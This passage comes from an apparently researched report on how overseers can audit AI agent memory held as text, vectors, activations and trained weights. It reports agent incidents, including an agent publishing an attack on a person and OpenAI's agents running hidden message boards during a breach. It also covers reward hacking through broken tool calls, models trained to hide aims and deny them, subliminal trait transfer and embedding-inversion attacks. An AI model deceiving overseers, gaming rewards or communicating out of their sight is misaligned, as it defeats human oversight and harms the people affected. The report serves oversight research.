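| Gemini | Before and during many hours of wasted play | The developer | High, for anyone who knew the game |
| MJ Rathbun | At an unknown time before the attack | The operator | Low, because the file looked tame |
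| OpenAI's agents | About 60 hours before the breach | OpenAI's staff | High, if they had stopped the test |

Explaining an agent's behavior from its notes is easier than predicting it, because the investigator already knows what the agent did. Shambaugh could search SOUL.md for anything that might lead an agent to attack a person, and "Don't stand down" was an obvious candidate. Suppose 1,000 people gave their agents a similar file and one agent published an attack. The line would be a good clue in that case, but an alarm that flagged every such file would be wrong 999 times. The reviewers in Zou and colleagues' study had the harder job of judging entries before anything had happened, and they kept most of the planted ones.

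Gemini's notes about the tea and OpenAI's message board were better warnings than SOUL.md because a reader could recognise the fault without waiting for the outcome. The notes about the tea contradicted a fact about the game, and the message board broke a rule that agents work alone, but nothing in SOUL.md contradicted a fact or broke a rule that the operator had set. An overseer who wants warnings from an agent's notes therefore has to list beforehand what the agent should never believe or do, and check the notes against that list.

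### Which failures become case reports

These four cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong with agents. Anthropic set up its shop as an experiment, the Pokémon player was broadcast publicly, Shambaugh could write about his own treatment, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its agents. In all four, enough text survived to reconstruct at least part of what happened. When an agent's notes are missing or were never readable, investigators may have little to report beyond the harm. A purchasing agent that slightly overpays one supplier for a year may never prompt an investigation.

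The sample also leaves out cases where reading the notes prevented harm. Suppose 100 agents each hold a dangerous entry, and users notice and delete 60 of the entries in time. Of the other 40 agents, perhaps four do something bad enough to reach the news. All four reports would describe notes that nobody acted on, although reading had prevented most of the harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why case reports like these can't measure how often notes give a useful warning.

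The people who write these reports have their own interests. MJ Rathbun's operator had reason to play down their part. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say the report discloses any cut that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried somewhat that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their wording choices, though they stand by their findings.

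Other cases may become public only if companies disclose them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as their own message board for about two months. US congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar incidents, and that the company had refused to answer.

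## Memory stored as vectors and activations

The investigators in those four cases had text to read, although OpenAI's agents had left far too much of it. Some agent memory is stored as numbers instead, and how well an overseer can audit it depends mostly on whether the system also keeps the original text.

### Text with a vector beside it

The vectors in stores such as Cloudflare's are embeddings, lists of numbers that an encoder model computes from pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Because the store keeps the text too, people can read the entries, but they can't easily predict which ones the agent will retrieve.

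When a request arrives, the software embeds it too, then ranks the stored entries by how similar their embeddings are to the request's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the request and $m$ is the embedding of an entry. The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths.

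Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the purchasing agent's embeddings had only two, the first larger for text about ordering and the second larger for text about approval. With these imaginary vectors, two requests would produce the following scores:

| Entry | Vector | "Order 400 brackets from an approved supplier" (4, 3) | "Has finance cleared our bracket supplier?" (5, 12) |
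|---|---|---|---|
| Delmar is an approved supplier | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Order brackets in boxes of 100 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Finance has not cleared Delmar | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.92 |

For the first request, the entry about Delmar's approval has a score of $(4\times3+3\times4)/(5\times5)=0.96$. If the agent retrieves the best two entries, it gets the approval and the advice about boxes, and places the order. The refusal from finance ranks third, so it never reaches the model, although the second request would have retrieved it. A reviewer who found the refusal in the store might wrongly conclude that the agent would consider it.

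With real embeddings, an overseer can run likely requests through the search and see what it returns. After an incident, they need a log of what the agent retrieved at the time. Ding and colleagues point out that without such a log, an audit can inspect only the current contents of the store.

MOSS, a system built to be easier to audit, retrieves entries with written database queries that anyone can rerun. According to *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026), its developers know of no embedding-based system that can show, for every response, which entries it retrieved, with which query and weights, and why. They have not yet tested MOSS on a benchmark, so it isn't clear whether using database queries lowers retrieval quality.

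### Memory without words

Other designs pass stored numbers straight to the model, an approach Hu and colleagues call latent memory. Developers want it mainly because rereading text takes a lot of computing resources. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

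An agent's memory can be stored as a key-value cache, which holds a key and a value for every token the model has read, at each of its layers. To process a new token, the model compares it with the stored keys and blends the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Saving the cache between sessions doesn't make it smaller. *KEEP* (2026), a memory system for agents that plan physical tasks, saves caches this way, and its storage grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

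A cartridge is a much smaller cache that developers produce by training. The model first writes practice conversations about a long text. Training then adjusts the numbers in the cartridge, leaving the model's weights alone, until the model's predictions with the cartridge resemble its predictions with the text:

$$\min_{C}\ \sum_{(s,\tilde{x})}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\tilde{x},s_{<t})\ \|\ p(\cdot\mid C,s_{<t})\big)$$

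$C$ is the cartridge, $\tilde{x}$ is a passage of the text, $s_{<t}$ is a practice conversation up to token $t$, and $p$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

In tests on long documents, answers from cartridges were as good as answers from the full text. The cartridges used 38.6 times less memory and raised a server's peak output by a factor of 26.4. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections. Eyuboglu and colleagues hope the method could also provide long-term memory for chatbots, but their reported tests used documents, not an agent's notes.

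Gist tokens, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2023, are a few vectors that stand in for a task's instructions. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to facts that an agent has observed. It compresses a 240-token passage into 15 vectors, which take up a sixteenth of the space in the context window. The model computes the vectors one at a time, using each as input for the next. The researchers first trained a decoder to repeat a text. They then froze the decoder and replaced the text with vectors, block by block, until the decoder could reproduce the text from the vectors alone.

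The researchers compared answers from the vectors, from text decoded out of the vectors, and from the original text:

| Test | Vectors used directly | Decoded text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 52% | 81% | 94% |
| SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia passages | 32% | 76% | 93% |
| LoCoMo, simulated conversations over many sessions | 29% | 54% | 70% |
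| LongMemEval, conversations with an assistant | 20% | 54% | 70% |

The model did much better when it read the decoded text. An overseer could then read exactly what the model reads, but decoding removes the saving in context and with it much of the appeal of latent memory. NextMem's vectors can also be used for retrieval, though they work less well than an ordinary encoder's. On LoCoMo, the top five results retrieved with NextMem's vectors included a relevant passage for 44 per cent of questions, compared with 80 per cent for the encoder.

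### Getting the text back

NextMem's decoder reproduces text well but not exactly. On a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect copy, it scored 0.96 on LoCoMo, 0.94 on LongMemEval and 0.86 on passages from English exams. At 0.96, roughly four words in a hundred are missing or wrong, and one of them could be the "not" in "finance has not cleared Delmar". The decoder also did slightly worse on short texts, possibly because it invented material, and many memory entries are short.

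With ICAE, an older compressor in the same tests, models answered 54 per cent of LoCoMo questions correctly when they used its vectors directly, compared with 29 per cent for NextMem's. But text decoded from ICAE's vectors was less faithful, scoring only 0.70. Zhang, Li and colleagues see a trade-off between faithful decoding and direct use. If it holds generally, making latent memory more useful to agents may make it harder for people to decode. The comparison is loose, though, because ICAE uses 128 vectors per passage.

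Embeddings have no built-in decoder, but security researchers have learned to recover text from them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding, and revises the guess. It recovered some texts exactly. *ALGEN* (2025) notes that vec2text needed one to five million training samples.

Later methods need much less. ALGEN trains a text generator on public data and then needs only a few leaked samples to align the target's embeddings with its own. ZSinvert, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), needs no separately trained model for each encoder and recovers the main information in a text, though not necessarily its wording. Zero2Text (2026) has a language model propose sentences and keeps those whose embeddings best match the target embedding. *Embedding Inference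 Attack* (2026) notes that all these attacks require either access to the encoder or a set of texts paired with their embeddings.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted vec2text to commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a memory entry. From embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the adapted method recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. These figures come from one method and a few datasets.

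That rate is high enough to matter for privacy but low for an audit, because more than half of the reconstructed entries would contain an error even in the better of these two categories. However, an overseer who has the encoder can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. If the two agree almost to the last digit, the reconstruction is very probably right. The same check shows whether an entry's vector still matches the text beside it, since somebody could have altered the vector to make the entry be retrieved more often.

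### Describing activations in words

Activations are harder to check this way, because they reflect what the model is doing with a text as well as the text itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The tests used models that researchers had trained to hold information that was not in the prompt:

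- Some models followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracles identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model.
- Others gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracles found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent.
- Others had learned facts about invented people, such as a favourite food. Given activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name, the oracles got about 14 per cent of the facts right for the openly available models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

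The oracles often guessed wrong, and their wrong answers could sound as confident as their right ones because they hadn't been trained to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in four ways but found only marginal gains in capability.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without being asked a question about it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model writes the description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the rebuilt activations scored between 0.6 and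 0.8.

Researchers at Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, and the team later traced the behavior to faulty training data. In a separate test, AI auditors with access to such descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

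The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these noticeably rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to be suspicious of individual details.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness. A true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself containing one to four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. An audit of agent memory depends on the second kind of comparison, because the overseer needs to know which of two statements about the same subject the agent holds, such as "finance has cleared Delmar"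 or "finance has not cleared Delmar".

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final phase of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, a small model that had invented a fact after a tool failed and hadn't admitted it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the record as fake. If the purchasing agent wrote "confirmed with finance on Monday" when no such exchange took place, its activations might similarly help show whether this was a mistake or a knowing fabrication. Activations could supplement readable notes in this way, but the results varied a lot between training runs.

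No published work appears to test these methods on memory that an agent carried from one session to another. The methods read activations that a model computes from text. A cartridge contains keys and values that were trained rather than computed from text, so a describer would have to be adapted to cartridges, and its accuracy might be quite different.

### What an overseer loses and keeps

| Task | Text beside a vector | Vectors or activations alone |
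|---|---|---|
| Read an entry | Directly | Through a decoder that makes errors |
| Search for "Delmar" | By word | At best by similarity |
| Compare two versions | By eye | By decoding both |
| Correct one claim | Edit the text and embed it again | Rebuild the item from corrected text, if anyone kept the text |
| Delete a whole item | Yes | Yes |
| Replay a task without an item | Yes | Yes |
| Watch what the agent does | Yes | Yes |

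An overseer would learn little from comparing the numbers in two versions of a memory. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added moderate random noise to NextMem's vectors, the decoded text hardly got worse. Two versions can therefore differ in every number and still hold the same facts, while changing one fact may alter the numbers no more than noise does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to correcting a single claim. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they took a text description of one activation, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout and changed related words to match. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. They made this edit while the model was running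 and did not test whether the method could correct a stored memory.

A memory stored as vectors or activations can still be deleted, because the system can leave it out without anyone understanding it. This matters because a stored memory can do harm when it isn't needed. In *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a loaded cartridge made the model worse at general questions and at following instructions, even when the request had nothing to do with the cartridge's document. This happened because the training objective covers only conversations about the document. A filter that removes the cartridge when a request seems unrelated restored the model's normal behaviour, and it made the right choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Mixing a small share of general examples into the training also helped.

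The drawback is that an overseer can't delete a single note from a cartridge. If the purchasing agent kept 200 notes about suppliers in a readable store, an overseer could delete the one about Delmar. If a developer had instead trained one cartridge on all 200, the overseer would have to delete the whole cartridge, or correct the source and train it again. Replay would show that the cartridge led to the order, but not which of the 200 notes did. *Learning to Remember* recommends testing whether compressed caches can support updating and forgetting.

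Replay matters more for memory stored this way because descriptions of activations are a poor substitute for it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted no better than the transcript alone whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

Some systems, such as *MemOS* (2025), combine plain text, activations and weights, so an overseer who reads all the text has still seen only part of the memory. Keeping the source text for every opaque item would help, but it shows only what the item was made from. Laguna and colleagues found that models with a cartridge often answered as though the cartridge's source document contained evidence that wasn't there. An overseer could read all 200 notes and find no approval for Delmar, yet the agent might still act as if one existed.

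## Memory trained into model weights

Training on past sessions changes the model itself, unlike a cartridge, which an overseer can remove. If a developer trains the purchasing agent's model on last month's work, whatever the model learns about Delmar is stored in the same weights that let it read an invoice, with no entry to open or delete. The overseer has to rely on the model's behavior, its activations, and whatever training data and earlier versions the developer kept.

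### How experience gets into weights

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model a little further on new material, such as records of past sessions. Some developers train the model to imitate good sessions. Others use reinforcement learning, which scores what the model did and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A cheaper kind of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model and trains a small set of add-on weights, known as an adapter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to adding a sticky note to a cookbook. If $W_0$ is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$:

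$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the tables $B$ and $A$ are, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million numbers, while at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 64,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. Software can leave out the adapter at any time to restore the original model.

A model could also update its weights while it works, learning about Delmar halfway through Monday's session. According to the forum post *When Memories Get Good*, attempts at this usually end in catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old, or allow only very small updates.

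Most products don't train memory into model weights. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most generative AI systems in use don't update their weights while they answer. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, companies instead collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it. Government testers rely on the weights staying fixed, because the model they examine is meant to be the one people use until the next release.

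The code editor company Cursor has shortened that cycle to hours. It turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next. Cursor says this pace is unusual because most other providers release a new model every few months.

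In Cursor's system, one model learns from all users, unlike an agent that remembers its own user. Businesses can already get their own add-on weights for some models, such as Gemini through Google's Vertex AI platform. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups working on learning after deployment, although some of them change an agent's notes or instructions rather than its weights. Memory in weights that grows from session to session is still at the research stage. One obstacle, as *RPMem* points out, is that companies routinely replace the model, and memory tied to the old weights doesn't carry over.

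Cursor also saw its models learn something close to a misaligned goal on the job. According to a summary of its post by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, models learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing its aim. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. A company that trains a purchasing agent on its own session records, and keeps them, has the same kind of access as the successful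 teams, but a customer who rents the agent can only query it.

Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI auditor that can repeat it. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or steering users towards emotional attachment. They trained some versions on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, then trained every version not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt.

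With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It had a helper model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine the model's internals did less well than this tool, and on the models trained most strongly against confession they did worse than ordinary chat. Even a successful attempt could leave an overseer with nine wrong guesses to rule out.

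Auditors' success varied widely with how the model had been trained. Averaged across tools, they succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, and in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. An agent trained on its past sessions also learns from demonstrations, but its developer would not normally train it to deny what it had learned, so the lower figure may understate how often auditors would succeed with such an agent.

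In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single adapter to make any copy state what it had learned. An AI auditor using this adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on AuditBench, against 53 per cent with the next best tool they compared. The advantage may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reached 58 per cent with their best tool.

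Shenoy and colleagues also applied the adapter to a reconstruction of Marks and colleagues' model, which had 52 biases to exploit. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. The answers never included the aim that connected the biases, so an overseer would still have had to guess it.

The adapter also often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training examples. It is better at noticing recent changes than older ones. The model reported a behaviour in 22 to 26 per cent of answers when researchers added it after building the adapter, but in 8 to 10 per cent when the behaviour was already in the model they built the adapter on. In an agent that learned month after month, this year's adapter would be built on a model that already contained last year's lessons, so those lessons would be harder to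 draw out.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Overseers who can't read a model may still be able to read the difference between two versions of it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for some narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens they averaged the difference in activations:

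$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $n$, in the middle layer of the model. They then looked up which words the average difference stood for, and added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect, which made the model produce text like its training data. An AI auditor running on GPT-5 received these results and could also query both versions. A second model graded its description of the training from 1 to 5:

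| What the auditor had | Identified the broad subject or aim (grade 2 or more) | Identified most of the details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no queries | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

The method needs the earlier version of the model but not the training data. It worked about as well on a smaller set of models when the earlier version was the raw model from before any chat training. But the traces come from narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special material with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the auditor could no longer identify even the subject on average, and broad chat training left little or no trace. A month of purchasing sessions, a handful of them involving Delmar, would fall somewhere between narrow training and broad chat training.

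Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with mixed data by comparing what the models predict. For every word or word-part $v$ in the vocabulary and every passage $x$, their method computes

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the score that a model gives to $v$ as the next token. It then counts how often each $v$ is among those whose scores rose most. Suppose the updated purchasing model gave "Delmar" a higher score than before in passages about gardening, football and tax. The name would reach the top of the list even if the model never actually wrote it in those passages.

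With this list, an AI auditor did better than with activation differences at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special material. On models with deliberately injected biases, one pass over the data turned up words related to more than a third of the biases. The method needs only the scores, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the weights if the company supplied scores from both versions. However, the list doesn't show what the model learned about a word. "Delmar" would be on it whether the model had learned that finance approved the firm or refused it.

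Simpler comparisons may do nearly as well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's plain descriptions of how two versions differ matched a method based on the models' internal features. If a company replaces its model with one of a different design, their activations no longer line up. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a way to compare them, but presents it as a first step that needs careful checking by other means.

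Frequent updates also make auditing harder. Saving a checkpoint every five hours produces about 34 a week. Neighbouring checkpoints might look almost identical while the first and last differ a good deal, as happened with the repeatedly rewritten notes, so an overseer would have to keep old checkpoints and compare across longer gaps.

### Beliefs that withstand questioning

Suppose a comparison did turn up Delmar, and the overseer asked the agent whether it was sure. How much the answer is worth depends on how the belief got there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts in three ways:

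- They put the fact in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions that another model had written.
- They used AlphaEdit, a method that alters the particular weights associated with a fact.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers asked the model to do tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly. For example, one fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one task was to write the software for a smart oven. Models with the fact in their prompt and fine-tuned models both used it. The edited models often repeated one aspect of the fact without applying it elsewhere.

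When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept it, except for the most absurd facts. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns, and some fine-tuned models tried to persuade it instead. Longer reasoning didn't correct the error either. One fine-tuned model recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

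A note in a text file reaches the model through its prompt, so these results suggest that the model can still doubt a note that contradicts its other knowledge. Text memory would have this advantage even if no person read the notes. Delmar's approval is a harder case, since nothing else the model knows contradicts it. The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted most deeply were plausible in the same way.

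They also tested the model with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, tested on a smaller Llama model and trained partly on other implanted facts, identified most of the tested facts as false. It missed every false event from after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five from shortly before.

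### When the training notes look harmless

Reading the notes and removing anything suspicious before training on them may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues took a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. They called this effect subliminal learning and also found it when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

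The effect has conditions. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments the teacher and student had to start from the same model or from models that behaved alike. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in openly available models it also depends on the adapter's rank, being strongest at 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and that it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a program puts ahead of the conversation. These are the shares of answers that mentioned a wolf after Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, at rank 32, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher:

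| System prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

Without any training, the rate was 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile, unstable way to pass on behaviour. That is fair for deliberate use, but an agent's memory could meet all the conditions by accident. The same model writes the notes and then learns from them, an adapter is an efficient way to store them, and the operator's system prompt stays the same between sessions.

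The dependence on the prompt also means that an auditor who tests an agent under a different prompt from the operator's could miss a trait that remains in its weights. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations of models, training each on filtered numbers generated by the one before. All the original models' answers mentioned owls, compared with 55.6 per cent after one step and 21.1 per cent after ten. In Redwood Research's scenario, by contrast, a value grows stronger as it passes through memory. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. Adding that shift to an untouched model made it talk about owls, even without the prompt. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three chains because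 those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rates are weak evidence about a typical model.

Nobody in this work trained a model on an agent's real notes. Vo and colleagues report a study by Aden-Ali and others in which ordinary language passed a trait even between models of different designs, so training on notes may be no safer than training on numbers. The trait may also change in transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that tests for only the teacher's own trait can miss other effects.

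Even if a reviewer deletes every note that mentions Delmar, training on the remaining notes could give the next version of the purchasing agent a preference for Delmar, if the model that wrote those notes had one. Reading the notes still catches false statements and bad instructions, which are probably the more common problem. But it can't rule out such a preference in the trained model, which has to be examined separately. Comparing models has had some success in finding trained-in preferences. Minder and colleagues' auditor identified the cat-loving model from activation differences alone, without querying it, though that is one model with very narrow training.

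### Five operations on text and on weights

| Operation | Text memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| List what the agent learned | In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), lessons are skills in ordinary language, which a person can read | Shenoy and colleagues' adapter drew out 16 of 52 biases, and it also reports behaviours that aren't there |
| Compare two dates | MemoryDojo compares copies from before and after a session and lists the changed entries | Minder and colleagues identified the subject for 91% of narrowly trained models, but not after mixing in equal amounts of ordinary text |
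| Trace one belief to its source | Liu and Zhao found that a note's own citations were enough to support it in 49 to 57.5% of cases | *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that even a correct trace may not explain how the data led to the behaviour |
| Correct one belief | A person edits the sentence, though Fan and colleagues showed that agents may follow an old fact that is still in view | Slocum and colleagues got shallow results from direct editing, and deep ones only from fine-tuning on 40,000 documents |
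| Roll back | Anthropic's stores keep earlier versions, by default for 30 days | Nief and colleagues switched adapters on and off, which removes everything the adapter holds |

The operations in the table usually work on text, though it can be hard to interpret the result or make sure that it takes effect, whereas the same operations on weights give partial or approximate answers.

The gap is widest for correction. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning was good at adding a belief, and an overseer might use it to train in the statement that finance has not cleared Delmar. But this would be a second round of training on top of the first, and Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether it would remove a belief implanted earlier by the same method. DeChant noted that unlearning, the removal of information from weights, is not a dependable alternative.

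Rolling back weights works well if someone kept the earlier version, but it can't remove one belief alone. If a false belief about Delmar enters the weights in week 10 and the overseer discovers it in week 40, going back to week 9 discards thirty weeks of learning. The developer could repeat the training without the sessions that caused the belief, but only if the company had kept all the sessions and could tell which ones to leave out. In a text store, the overseer would delete the entry and any later notes based on it, and the agent would keep the rest.

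### The case for putting memory in weights anyway

Memory in weights can improve an agent's work, and developers have measured this on real users. Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, reports that Cursor compared Composer 1.5 with and without live training. With it, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Updates every few hours could add up to much larger gains. Cursor's newer Tab model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

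Memory trained into weights also has practical advantages. It takes up none of the context window and affects every answer, whereas agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests largely ignored their condensed lessons. A developer who wants an agent to absorb a way of working, and not just look things up, has good reason to train it into the weights.

The tools for reading weights are also improving. *Diff Mining*, which appeared less than a year after Minder and colleagues' paper, succeeded on mixed data on which the older method had failed. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on Qwen models, the share of hidden behaviours that models correctly described rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion, so larger models may be easier to question. However, Slocum and colleagues found that implanting false beliefs also works better in larger models. The behaviours in Shenoy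 and colleagues' comparison resembled those the adapter was trained on, and gains on the unfamiliar AuditBench models levelled off as the researchers added more kinds of training example. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a concerning behaviour emerged more diffusely.

It is less clear whether developers have to give up readable memory to get the gains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that agents can learn from feedback in ordinary work while their weights stay frozen. *When Memories Get Good* goes further and claims that memory in the prompt can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but does not test the claim. A fair test would give the same feedback to two copies of an agent, one that wrote notes and one that trained on those notes, and compare both their performance and how much an auditor could find out about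 each.

For now, the best results in auditing weights depend on access to the model's history. Marks and colleagues' successful teams had the training data, both comparison methods need the earlier version of the model, and an introspection adapter works only on models that share the base model it was built on. Developers have these things if they keep them, but users of a commercial assistant have none of them and can only ask the model questions.
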